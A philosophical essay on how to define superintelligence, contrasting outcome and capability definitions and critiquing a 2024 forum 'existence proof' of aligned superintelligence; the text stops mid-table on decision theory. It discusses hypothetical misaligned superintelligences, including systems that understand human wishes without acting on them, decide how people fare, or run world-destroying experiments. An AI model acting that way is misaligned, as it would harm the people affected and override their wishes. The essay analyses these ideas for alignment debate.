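# Defining superintelligence by outcome or by capability, and what each definition can settle

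## Stating the claim and sorting the definitions

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent, usually a machine, whose intelligence far exceeds that of the most gifted people. Philosophers, computer scientists and policy writers argue about whether anyone could build one, whether it would be dangerous, and whether its builders could make it act as people want. Opposing sides often define the word differently without noticing.

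Suppose a machine plays poker better than anyone alive and also outperforms the best people at physics, drafting contracts and reading faces. It still loses some hands because it is dealt bad cards. Ruth and Tom agree about all of this, including its win rate. Ruth uses "superintelligence" for anything that beats every human, so she says that superintelligence is possible and that this machine is one. Tom uses the word for something that always gets the best result. This machine doesn't, and neither will any successor that has to bet before it sees the cards, so he says that superintelligence is impossible. No experiment on the machine would settle their disagreement, because they already agree on how every experiment would come out.

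### Good's definition and Bostrom's two

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave an early definition that is still quoted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

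Part of that follows from the definition. If people designed the machine, and the machine far surpasses people at design, then it can design something better than itself, as long as a better design exists. But the word "unquestionably" also assumes things the definition doesn't include: that better designs remain at every round, that somebody supplies the materials and money, and that the machine or its owner chooses to pursue them. Good also left control out of the definition. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that would be unnecessary if ultraintelligence included docility.

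The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what it is made of (a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they aren't intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, the scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation.

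In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This replaces "best human brains" with "humans", so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the comparison is with an average person, the best person or everybody together. It's also unclear whose interest picks out the domains. Both of Bostrom's wordings have a hedge ("practically", "virtually") that Good's lacks. The hedge matters because nobody can far surpass a competent adult at noughts and crosses, where good play on both sides always ends in a draw. If that counts as an intellectual activity, then Good's definition, read literally, rules out every possible machine.

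These definitions differ in two separate ways: what someone has to examine in the machine, and where the standard comes from. Under an *outcome definition*, a system is superintelligent because of the results it brings about. Tom's definition is of this kind, as is the one used in a 2024 attempt to prove that aligned superintelligence is possible, which applies the word to whatever achieves the best outcome. Under a *capability definition*, a system is superintelligent because it can do specified tasks to a specified standard, whether or not it ever does them. Under a *human-comparison definition*, the standard is the performance of some person or group of people, as in the definitions used by the philosopher David Chalmers and by researchers at Google DeepMind.

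Most real definitions are mixtures. Good's is a capability definition, since it uses the word "can", but it sets the bar by comparison with humans. Bostrom's are similar, though the word "performance" in the 2014 version slightly suggests results. The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments. It measures results, but over so many environments that Legg and Hutter could offer it as a measure of ability, and it makes no comparison with humans. The labels are therefore most useful for describing the part of a definition that an argument relies on. For example, inferring that a machine could outwit a general staff relies on the human comparison, while inferring that the world would go well relies on an outcome.

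### What a definition allows anyone to conclude

Good wrote "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as", and Bostrom wrote "we mean", so both were giving stipulative definitions. A *stipulative definition* is a decision to use a word in a certain sense, which need not match earlier use. Hitchcock points out in *Definition*, a practical guide to making and judging definitions, that a stipulation is neither true nor false, though it can be wise or unwise. World Bank researchers made one when they changed the line for extreme poverty from a daily income of $1.25 in 2005 prices to $1.90 in 2011 prices. Nobody can count the extremely poor without some such line, but moving it did not change anyone's income.

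We can stipulate any meaning for a word, but the stipulation must not establish anything new about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses the invented word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. This makes "raimexes are rational" certain, but it doesn't show whether any raimexes exist. Logicians call the general rule conservativeness. Let L be a language, and let L⁺ be the same language with a new word and its definition added. The definition is conservative if every sentence of L that can be proved in L⁺ could already be proved in L. So if nobody can prove "there could be a machine that always gets the best result" in those plain words, they still can't prove it after properly defining a superintelligence as such a machine.

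A writer can define a predicate, such as "x is a superintelligence", just by giving a condition on x, even if nothing meets it. To define a name, such as "Omega" for *the* agent that gets the best result, a writer working in classical logic must first prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Neither definition proves that anything fits it. Anselm's argument for the existence of God is the classic example of a proof whose key step is a definition, in this case the definition of "God".

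Good himself overreached in this way, perhaps half-jokingly. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". But he defined the machine by its intellectual activities, not its worth. A machine that could far surpass Keynes would be worth little if it sat idle.

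A *reportive definition* is a claim about how people already use a word, so it can be wrong. Hitchcock treats it as a hypothesis to test against examples. Defining a house as a building for a single family is too narrow, because people say "this duplex is a fine house". Defining it as any building for people to live in is too broad, because that includes apartment blocks. Bostrom's definition is a stipulation, but his remark about companies is a similar check. He wanted to see whether the definition included things he did not want to call superintelligences.

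Such tests are harder than usual here because superintelligence may not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes definitions with no *actual* counterexamples from definitions with no *possible* ones. If there are no superintelligences today, the weaker standard is nearly worthless, because any definition that nothing existing meets would pass, including "a superintelligence is a machine with a billion wheels." We therefore have to test definitions against imaginary cases like the poker machine, and people's intuitions about those are less steady than about duplexes.

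A stipulation can also turn into common usage. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book, calls Bostrom's early wording "canonical". Writers may still use the word in another sense, but they should now warn their readers. Hitchcock adds that anyone who stipulates a meaning should not exploit the emotional or evaluative associations of the word's older use. Those associations are strong for "superintelligence", so if a writer proves something about a very modest device under that name, readers will think the result is about the thing they hoped for or feared.

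Most careful definitions of a disputed word fall between report and stipulation. They respect the word's central uses and stipulate the rest, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. Set theory, for example, defines the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Nobody had that set in mind when they spoke of a pair, but the definition succeeds because it preserves the one fact mathematicians need, that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members match and their second members match. By the same standard, a definition of superintelligence can be odd and still succeed, but it fails if it loses what people wanted the word for. In an argument about danger, that is presumably the idea of something that could outthink them.

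An *operational definition* ties a word to a test. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what it meant to say that he had reached them. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On that doctrine, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both, as a convenience, if the two methods agree wherever both apply.

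Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the doctrine as extreme. Hitchcock keeps a milder version, in which a test is one way to find out whether a word applies and there may be others. In his example, a person who scores n on a named intelligence test, under standard conditions, *probably* has an IQ of *approximately* n. A test of this kind lets people agree quickly on whether a machine passes, but a pass alone doesn't show that the machine has what the test was meant to measure. A shopper who judges melons by smelling and shaking them can check the method by cutting a few open. There is no known superintelligence to check a test against in this way, and an exam with a human-written answer key can't measure ability much beyond roughly what people know, just as Bridgman's gauges worked only over a limited range. His rule for new gauges sets a minimum requirement here too, which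 is that a test of superhuman ability should agree with the ordinary tests in the range where both work.

### Three senses of "possible"

Once Ruth and Tom have settled what the word means, "superintelligence is possible" can still be any of three claims.

The claim that superintelligence is possible may mean that it is *logically* possible, that is, free of contradiction. To show this, it is enough to describe a consistent world, however strange, in which something meets the definition. A machine that calls every coin toss correctly is logically possible, because an endless run of luck involves no contradiction. A machine that beats every opponent at chess is logically impossible if a copy of itself counts as an opponent, because the two can't both win.

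Something is *physically* possible if the laws of nature allow it, so establishing this takes a physical argument. Bostrom cites the Bekenstein bound, an upper limit on the information that a given volume can hold using a given amount of energy. Together with the speed of light, it implies that computing power can't grow exponentially forever unless new physics is discovered. This is a problem for a definition that includes the word "unlimited", but much less of a problem for one that requires a machine to be smarter than a brain, since a brain is itself a physical object of modest size.

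A thing is *practically* possible if actual builders could make it with the money, methods and time they have. A working example would prove this, and without one people argue from costs and trends. In the 1960s, Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about $100 billion, at $10 a neuron, and doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, compared with 1.5 × 10¹² for the fastest supercomputer of December 1997. If processor speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, a supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and the upper one in about 2015 or 2024.

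He cautioned that hardware also needs software, and he thought the trend probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so. After that, forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically feasible. They can use a feasibility study to predict, at best, what will happen if people want it to happen, but not when it will happen.

Whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but the converses don't hold. A consistent model of superintelligence therefore establishes only that it is logically possible, while a contradiction would rule out all three kinds of possibility. The draft chapter on the value of superintelligence grants that a system with superlative capacities along every dimension of intelligence is logically possible. It then says that nobody has any idea how to build one, and that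 such a system might need so much computing power and time that its answers would arrive too late to help with climate change. These objections are consistent with the concession, though a hurried reader could quote either as the chapter's verdict on whether superintelligence is possible.

### Some, every, and the likely ones

"Superintelligence can be safe" needs the same treatment. Call a system aligned if it acts as the people concerned want it to. One claim is that *some* superintelligence is aligned. Its opposite is that *every* superintelligence is misaligned. With S for "is a superintelligence" and A for "is aligned", these are

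∃x (S(x) ∧ A(x)) and ∀x (S(x) → ¬A(x)),

and each is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is true and the other false. Before anyone can say which, they have to decide what x ranges over. If it ranges over machines that exist today, and none of those is a superintelligence, then "every superintelligence is misaligned" comes out true for the empty reason that there aren't any. So does "every superintelligence is aligned". The claims are only interesting about possible systems, which means that each speaker has to say possible in which sense.

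A single example is enough to establish "some". For logical possibility, the example can be a consistent description, but for physical possibility it has to be a design that the laws of nature permit. Establishing "every" requires an argument that anything meeting the definition must act against people's wishes, since no number of examples is enough. Good's and Bostrom's definitions provide little basis for such an argument because neither mentions the machine's goals.

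Most people are concerned with a third claim, that the superintelligences developers are *likely* to build are aligned. "Every superintelligence is misaligned" would refute this claim, but "some superintelligence is aligned" is far from proving it, because a possible outcome can still be very unlikely, like a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order. The relevant evidence is how developers train their systems, how much pressure they are under to hurry, how present systems behave, and whether good behaviour lasts as systems become more able. At best, this evidence supports a probability, which also depends on the definition, since a less demanding definition includes more machines and earlier ones.

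A definition can settle the safety question by accident. If "the best outcome" means the best outcome for people, then every superintelligence is aligned by definition, just as every raimex is rational by definition, and the result is no more informative. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* reports a subtler argument, citing Müller and Cannon, that a maximally intelligent system would inevitably understand human intentions and goals and therefore cannot be misaligned. The chapter grants that this argument has some merit. As it stands, though, the argument is incomplete, because a system could understand what people want without acting on it, as a confidence trickster does with his victim. The conclusion needs a further premise about the system's own aims, which a definition in terms of intelligence does not contain unless someone adds it.

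Anyone judging one of these arguments, or writing a definition for one, would do well to write out the full claim first, making explicit the sense of "possible" and the "some", "every" or "likely". Next they can replace every "superintelligence" with the stated definition and check whether the conclusion is still the claim in dispute. If it is, they can work out what a machine would need to meet the definition, including how much of that is ability and how much is power or luck, and which humans it has to beat. Arguments about possibility and safety come after that, because they need a settled description of the machine.

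## Testing a definition by substitution: the 2024 existence proof

In September 2024 a writer who posts as Roko published *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The argument itself is on his blog, Transhuman Axiology. He wanted to refute a claim he had often seen, that aligned superintelligence may be impossible even in principle. "Nonconstructive" means that he tries to show that such a thing can exist without saying how to build it, just as someone can know that some six-digit code opens a safe without knowing the code.

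Most pessimists about AI don't hold the view he was attacking. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, that he wasn't claiming anything was impossible in principle. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that nobody has that textbook. One LessWrong commenter does call the alignment of "superintelligent, learning, goal-seeking entities" impossible, and thinks the best people can hope for is that the machines keep them as pets. A valid proof would refute the commenter but not Yudkowsky.

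### How the proof works

In outline, Roko argues as follows.

1. Consider the states of the world that people could bring about. Each has a list of instructions for reaching it, and Roko caps the length of the list, in bits, at the number of neurons in all the human brains on Earth. Only finitely many lists fit under the cap, so there are only finitely many such states.
2. Rank the states by how desirable they are. A finite ranking has a top, so one of the states is the best, or several tie.
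3. If a group of human advisers could reach the best state, they would do it by giving certain outputs in response to certain inputs. A lookup table, which is a list pairing each possible input with an output, could contain the same outputs.
4. A finite-depth Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates with no loops) can compute any finite lookup table. So some computational process would reach the best state.
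5. A process that reaches the state you want is aligned, and a process that achieves the best possible outcome is a superintelligence. So an aligned superintelligence exists, at least as a mathematical object.

The first four steps are fairly sound. Step 2 assumes that somebody has preferences consistent enough to rank by, but Roko treats that as a separate problem because he takes alignment to mean getting from a given ranking to the actions that serve it. The sharpest critic in the discussion, drocta, was willing to suppose in *All of drocta's Comments + Replies* that a machine can produce any output that people can. It is also unclear whether anything physical could hold the table, since that depends on what achieving the best outcome requires. Roko replied that he had claimed only that the function exists. He was arguing about logical possibility, and he wrote that until his proof there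 had been a real possibility that aligned superintelligence was logically impossible.

The trouble is in the second half of step 5.

### The parody proof

drocta asked how it follows that the lookup table is a superintelligence. Roko replied by asking whether it wasn't enough that the table achieves the best possible outcome, and what other criteria anyone would want.

drocta replied that this isn't enough to show that a superintelligence is compatible with the best possible outcome, and offered a parody while admitting it was somewhat unfair. Suppose we have achieved the best possible outcome by some method. We would want nothing more from a superintelligence, so we call that method "a superintelligence". Therefore, a superintelligence can produce the best possible outcome. The method could be a peace treaty or a run of good harvests.

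A second example from drocta is less extreme. Suppose "superintelligence" means a computer with a clock speed above some number N. Someone might show convincingly that such a computer can lead to good outcomes, for instance by using one to schedule operations at a hospital. This wouldn't reassure anyone who was worried about superintelligence, because they weren't worried about clock speeds.

The fault is easy to see in symbols. Let C(x) mean that x is a computational process, B(x) that x achieves the best possible outcome, and S(x) that x is superintelligent in the ordinary sense, which is roughly that it is far more intelligent than any human. Steps 1 to 4 support

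∃x (C(x) ∧ B(x)),

that some computational process achieves the best outcome. The claim in dispute is

∃x (S(x) ∧ B(x)),

that something both is superintelligent and achieves the best outcome. Roko and drocta agree that any superintelligence would presumably be a computational process. That would help if Roko had shown something about *every* computational process, since it would then hold for superintelligences too. He has only shown something about *some* computational process. Every penguin is a bird and some birds can fly, but no penguin can.

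To get from the first formula to the second, Roko needs

∀x ((C(x) ∧ B(x)) → S(x)),

that any computational process which achieves the best outcome is superintelligent in the ordinary sense. This is an example of a *bridge premise*, the extra claim that takes an argument from "meets the stated definition" to "is superintelligent in the sense people care about". Roko's definition makes the premise look free. If S simply *means* "computational process that achieves the best outcome", then the premise is true by decree, but the second formula has become a repetition of the first.

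### Running the substitution test

The parody suggests a general check called the *substitution test*. A reader replaces a term with its stated definition throughout an argument and asks whether the conclusion is still the claim in dispute. If it is, the argument depends on its steps and not on the choice of word. If not, the writer has to state and defend a bridge premise that connects the conclusion to the disputed claim.

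Roko's conclusion is that an aligned superintelligence is possible. After substitution, it becomes "there could be a computational process that achieves the best possible outcome and reaches the state you want." If the best outcome is the state you want, the second half adds nothing. The first half is still a real claim, and steps 1 to 4 are an argument for it. But the commenter who expects people to end up as pets can accept that claim and still expect this, because the commenter was talking about entities that learn and seek goals. A fixed table of inputs and outputs doesn't learn, and nothing in the proof shows that it has goals.

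So the proof fails the test, and we need to ask whether the bridge premise is true. When pressed, Roko stated it openly, saying that any computation that gets you the best possible outcome counts as a superintelligence and that he didn't think anyone would disagree. Stated this way, the premise is a claim about how people use the word, so we can look for counterexamples.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* contains a good candidate, although he devised it for another purpose. His Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building might use it to get her out. The pump isn't sentient, and it doesn't have to work anything out. If its owner could specify the best possible outcome, the pump would deliver it by resetting time until it happened. Few people would call the pump superintelligent.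 Roko could object that a time machine isn't a computational process, but his own lookup table raises a similar doubt. To reach the best state, the table needs the right outputs only for inputs that actually arise, so every other entry could be gibberish.

A more damaging counterexample comes from the opponents' own hypothesis. Suppose every world containing a machine far more intelligent than people turns out badly. Then the best possible outcome is one in which nobody builds such a machine. A simple program could achieve that outcome by printing a message that persuades the right committee not to build one. By the bridge premise, that program is a superintelligence. The premise is therefore false if the opponents are right, so anyone who assumes it is assuming that they are wrong. drocta raises the same worry in a later reply, arguing that someone who suspects that superintelligence can't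 produce desirable outcomes will also suspect that the best futures contain no superintelligence, and that whatever process achieves them isn't one.

The same reply applies in politics. Suppose someone thinks that a loosely defined ideology can never lead to good government. They wouldn't be persuaded if someone else defined the ideology as whichever government procedure gets the best results, and then proved that such a procedure exists. They would say that the ideology generally has properties P and Q, and that nobody has shown that either is compatible with governing well. They would be right even if P and Q were fuzzy.

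Passing the substitution test doesn't make an argument good. Another commenter under Roko's post sketched an aligned system that starts from a superintelligence able to model people and the world very accurately. The system predicts how desirable a representative sample of people would find each possible state of the world, giving less weight to people who are drunk or ill and allowing for later changes of mind. It then averages their opinions, lowers the scores of states it is unsure about, and plans how to reach the state with the highest score. "Superintelligence" here means a highly capable system, and the alignment has to come from the later steps. The conclusion is about the right kind of system, but the argument still depends on whether those steps work.

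Roko doubted that they do. He compared the plan to hiring a childminder by searching for the highest ratio of quality to cost, which is probably fine with 20 local childminders. Searching every arrangement of matter that fits in a two-metre cube is very dangerous, because the cube could hold things that are bad in ways you don't understand. The other commenter replied that the system should distrust unfamiliar options more as the search gets larger. Choosing one of 20 childminders takes only log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of selection, while choosing one arrangement of matter takes a large multiple of Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10²³) of bits. Roko remained sceptical, and his caution also applies to his own proof. Knowing that a best table exists is harmless, but anyone who wanted to use it would have to search for it, which carries the same risk.

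### Naming the missing property

Roko also complained, fairly, that people who use "superintelligence" colloquially never define it. If nobody can say what would count as one, then the claim that "aligned superintelligence is impossible" is no better founded than his conclusion. He asked his critics to name the property his definition leaves out.

One answer, from drocta, was that the system must be more intelligent than any human, in some reasonable sense of "more intelligent" that Roko could choose. If Roko showed that having such a program is compatible with the best outcome, drocta would accept the result for that sense. For the program to count as aligned, though, it might also have to *produce* the outcome, not just exist when it happens. This standard seems generous to me, but the proof doesn't meet it, because Roko never picks one precise sense and shows that his table satisfies it.

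Another critic said that a superintelligence must beat humans "in all endeavours by miles", including in exploring novel paths. When Roko asked how many humans, the critic answered 10 billion. The critic also expected such a system to improve itself almost without limit. A model that agreed never to modify itself in an exploratory way wouldn't be superintelligent, the critic argued, because even humans modify themselves when they see an advantage.

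Roko replied that these were two conflicting definitions. A machine that beats humans at everything will beat them both at doing AI research and at *not* doing it, so by the critic's own definition it must be able to go the whole lifetime of the universe without doing any. The critic objected that impotence is only a limitation, so nobody can be better at it. Roko answered that a machine worse than a human at permanently disabling itself would be subhuman at one task, and therefore not a superintelligence.

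The argument depends on the word "able". A pianist who can play very loudly can also sit with her hands in her lap, because she never has to do both at once. In the same way, a machine can be able to do AI research and able to leave it alone. So Roko is right that "can beat humans at everything" doesn't imply "will improve itself". Anyone who wants self-improvement in the definition has to add a separate clause about what the machine does, and such a clause can settle the safety question before anyone has argued about it. But Roko has shown only that the machine could abstain, not that it would.

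His rejoinder also shows that the critic's definition is too strict. Most people already do no AI research, so no machine can be better than they are at avoiding it, let alone by a wide margin. Good's definition had the same problem with noughts and crosses, and a hedge like Bostrom's "virtually all" fixes both. Roko himself objected that the critic's definition assumes that problems have a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever handles the hard ones must also be better at all the others.

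Even so, the critic did what Roko asked, and the properties count against the proof. Steps 1 to 4 show only that the table gets one result, not that it could beat anyone at anything else or explore a path its entries don't already cover. A fixed table also can't improve itself, because it can't change its own entries.

### States, processes and side effects

The critic who wanted self-improvement also thought the proof was too static, because people want a process that maintains certain properties indefinitely rather than a world that reaches one good state and stops. The properties they want might also contradict each other. A circuit without loops is a poor model of such a process because it turns one input into one output and then stops, unless something feeds its outputs back in.

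Roko said he could make the same arguments about processes, and he is probably right for any process of limited length. He can rank whole histories of the world instead of states, and have the table give an output for every possible sequence of inputs received so far. If there are finitely many histories, one is still the best. A process meant to continue forever would need a further argument, because the number of histories is no longer obviously finite.

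Switching to processes doesn't help with the critic's other objection. People who call aligned superintelligence impossible are usually talking about what superintelligence brings with it. Let M(w) mean that a possible future w contains a superintelligence, and G(w) that w is acceptable, meaning that the chance of certain very bad things stays low. The impossibility claim is

∀w (M(w) → ¬G(w)),

and this is perfectly consistent with ∃w G(w). There can be plenty of acceptable futures, as long as none of them contains a superintelligence. To refute the claim, Roko needs a future that is acceptable and has a superintelligence in it.

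The critic didn't believe the impossibility claim but gave an example of how it could be true. Perhaps sufficiently advanced experiments in quantum gravity destroy everything nearby, even when the experimenters are careful and reasonable. A very intelligent system would become able to run such experiments and might reasonably but wrongly judge them safe. A less intelligent civilisation would never be able to run them.

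Roko asked whether a team of sufficiently wise humans could keep the chance of such disasters small. If so, he said, a lookup table with the same outputs could too. The critic answered that the humans would be too impotent to wreck the world, which isn't the same as producing a safe one. Roko replied that an AI can also be impotent, and the critic said that in that case it isn't a superintelligence. I think the whole dispute is about whether an impotent AI counts as one. It does under Roko's definition, because it can achieve the best outcome, but not under the definition that made people worry.

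A different commenter pointed out that a real machine affects the world through more than its outputs, since it also gives off heat and takes time to compute. Roko answered that his table is a mathematical object, so it is in effect infinitely fast, and that a practical approximation of it would give off less waste heat than a team of human advisers. The commenter replied that a machine in the world is part of the outcome, however little heat it gives off, so the right outputs depend partly on the effects of running the machine. Roko's answer may be enough for a claim about mathematical existence, but his opponents' claim is about what happens when a superintelligence is present in the world, so it doesn't cover a function that exists only mathematically.

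### A simpler argument from restraint

Partway through the exchange, the critic who had pressed for self-improvement accepted Roko's conclusion, but not his proof. The critic's much shorter argument was that a system far more capable than people should also be better than they are at refraining from using its capabilities, so it could avoid doing harm by disabling itself enough.

This argument passes the substitution test. "Superintelligence" keeps its ordinary meaning throughout, and the argument needs no bridge premise. However, the critic weakened the meaning of "aligned". Until now, the word has meant that a system acts as the people concerned want it to. Here it means only that the system doesn't make things notably worse than they would have been without it.

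The argument still has to get from "could refrain" to "does refrain". For logical possibility the step is small, since having great ability doesn't entail using it. For physical possibility, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong offers a more substantial argument that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals can exist in our universe. He means this to cover both physically possible agents and theoretical ones like AIXI, an idealised design too demanding to run. If he is right, such an agent could have the goal of not interfering. Unlike Roko, Armstrong starts with agents that are already very able and then asks what they could want, so he doesn't need to define ability by its results.

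I find the argument from restraint fairly convincing. It makes it hard to believe that *every* possible superintelligence would be a disaster, but it supports very little else. Building the machine uses up resources, and somebody else might copy the design and leave out the restraint, so even an idle superintelligence could leave the world worse off. An idle superintelligence also wouldn't satisfy many people. Yudkowsky describes his standard in *AGI Ruin* as minimal, since he asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives, but he asks it of a system useful enough to matter. The argument also doesn't answer the commenter who compared people to pets and objected that the machine would decide how they fare, because a machine that chooses to leave people alone has still made that decision for them.

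An AI that imitates people could be "aligned" in a somewhat stronger sense. Roko claimed that for any desirable outcome a group of human advisers could bring about, some AI could do the same. The same critic thought this was obviously true, because a superintelligence could emulate the group as precisely as necessary. But copying people takes detailed knowledge of them as well as general ability. A chess grandmaster can easily beat a beginner without being able to predict the beginner's next blunder. Still, a system with enough knowledge and ability could presumably emulate the group, and it would then be as good for the world as the people it copied.

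Roko develops this idea in a separate argument, where he assumes that for any human there is a machine whose outputs no detector using up to 10³⁵ computing operations can statistically tell apart from that person's. He then imagines replacing everyone in the world's chain of command with their machine copy, one at a time, starting with the President of the United States. If any replacement made a detectable difference to how the world went, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the copy from the original, which contradicts the assumption. So every outcome would be as likely with the copies as with the people they replaced. Roko calls a system aligned if it meets this condition.

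The substitution argument has a gap, because small differences can add up. If each replacement shifts the probability of some outcome by at most ε, n replacements can shift it by as much as nε. With 8 billion people and an ε of one in ten billion, which is too small for any realistic test to detect, the total could reach 0.8. The copies would therefore have to be far more accurate than any test of a single copy could confirm.

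The definition of "aligned" is also very easy to satisfy. If present governments are heading for a nuclear war, a system of copies that starts the same war counts as aligned. Roko's stronger version requires the system to do as well, by some chosen measure of value, as the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans with roughly the Earth's present resources. He describes such a team as vastly superhuman. But it would be an organisation of human-level minds, and Bostrom deliberately excluded organisations from his definition because they aren't intellects. Under Bostrom's wording, this argument also needs a bridge premise that a large and well-organised enough group of human-level machines is what people mean by a superintelligence.

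## Working out what "achieves the best outcome" demands

Roko's definition calls a system superintelligent if it achieves the best possible outcome. How demanding this is depends on what "possible" means. One reading is so weak that even an inert object such as a doorstop qualifies, while another is so strict that nothing ever will.

### Policies and optimal policies

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the standard set-up from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, including histories that never come up. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward it earns there on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy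 is *optimal* in an environment if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy has a higher value from that point on.

If there are finitely many policies, at least one of them is best. For example, in a game of three rounds, the player presses one of two buttons each round and then sees a red or a green light. There is one situation to plan for in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. A policy picks a button for each of these seven situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. Once each policy has a score, we can compare the first two, keep the better one, and compare it with the next until none are left. After 127 comparisons, the remaining policy is best, perhaps tied with others.

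This works for any game and any scores. If all 128 policies lose, the best one is the one that loses least badly. So the existence of a best policy doesn't show that it is good or that following it takes any intelligence. Roko's ranking step has this form, so it is fairly safe but establishes little.

With infinitely many policies, there may be no best one. Suppose a player can stop at any step, and scores 1 − 1/n for stopping at step n and 0 for never stopping. Stopping one step later always scores higher, so a player who always waits for the higher score never stops and gets 0. No agent, however intelligent, can achieve the best outcome in this game, because there isn't one. But a player can easily get within a thousandth of the upper limit, 1, by stopping at step 1,000.

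Discounting future rewards can ensure that a best policy exists. If an agent can stop at any step n for a payment of 1 − 1/n, it always gains by waiting, so no stopping point is best. But if a payment at step n is worth only 0.9ⁿ of its face value, stopping at step 4 is best, at about 0.492, compared with 0.486 at step 3 and 0.472 at step 5. Leike and Hutter rely on a more general guarantee. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the weights on all future steps add up to a finite total. An optimal policy then exists in every environment they consider. A writer who defines superintelligence by the best outcome over an endless future, without any such condition, may have defined something that can't exist. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would then show only that there is no best policy to find, not that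 a system's abilities are limited.

### Optimal without intelligence, and the reverse

Suppose a safe opens with the code 402917, and a machine does nothing except enter 402917. It opens the safe on the first try. No policy does better, so the machine's policy is optimal. But the machine hasn't worked anything out, and it will fail on a safe with a different code.

A doorstop always achieves the best outcome available to it, because its only available action is to stay where it is. A system can also be optimal because its task is easy. A book that lists the right reply to every position in noughts and crosses never loses if its replies are followed, and no player can guarantee a better result. The list would fit in a book because there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks.

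In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe an extreme case in which the environment is very complex, with intricate relationships between what the agent does and what it sees, but always gives the maximum reward. Every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing, so an observer who saw only the rewards might be very impressed by any agent.

Achieving the best outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. Suppose a chess grandmaster takes over a game from a beginner at a point where every legal move leads to checkmate. She loses, but nobody thinks she is a worse player for it. If we defined chess skill by wins, we would rank her below another beginner who takes over a winning position, blunders twice and still wins.

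### Best in hindsight and best on the information

"The best action" can mean either the action that turns out best (*best in hindsight*) or the action with the highest expected value given what the agent knows (*best on the information*).

With the safe, entering 402917 is best in hindsight. But for an agent with no information about the code, all million six-digit codes are equally good choices. Whatever method the agent uses, its probabilities of entering the various codes add up to 1, so its chance of success, averaged over the million possible correct codes, is exactly one in a million. Greater intelligence can't improve on that.

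Intelligence starts to matter when the agent has repeated attempts or a clue to work with. If it may keep trying, working through the codes in order takes about 500,000 attempts on average, while guessing at random and forgetting earlier guesses takes a million. If it notices a birthday card on the desk and suspects that the owner used a date, it has about 36,500 dates in a century to choose from, which improves its first guess by a factor of about 27. That guess will still usually fail, so the machine that has only the number 402917 does better at this safe.

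Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "yes" gets the player the note, and answering "no" loses it. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player says "yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say "no" and live, through what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They conclude that an intelligent agent need not succeed in any given situation, but should take the actions that we would expect to be most likely to succeed. Although their measure of intelligence is the best-known one based on results, they reject hindsight as the standard.

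Economists and statisticians draw the same distinction in decision theory. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) use the standard framework, in which an agent chooses an action c, the world is in some state s, and w(c, s) measures how well things go. The agent wants to maximise w(c, s\*), where s\* is the true state, but doesn't know s\*. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting", because the best action usually depends on the state.

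Almost everyone agrees that an agent should discard an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. People disagree about how to choose among the actions that remain. Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before she knows whether the summer will be wet.

| Crop | Profit if wet | Profit if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Beans | 7 | 3 |
| Millet | 4 | 4 |

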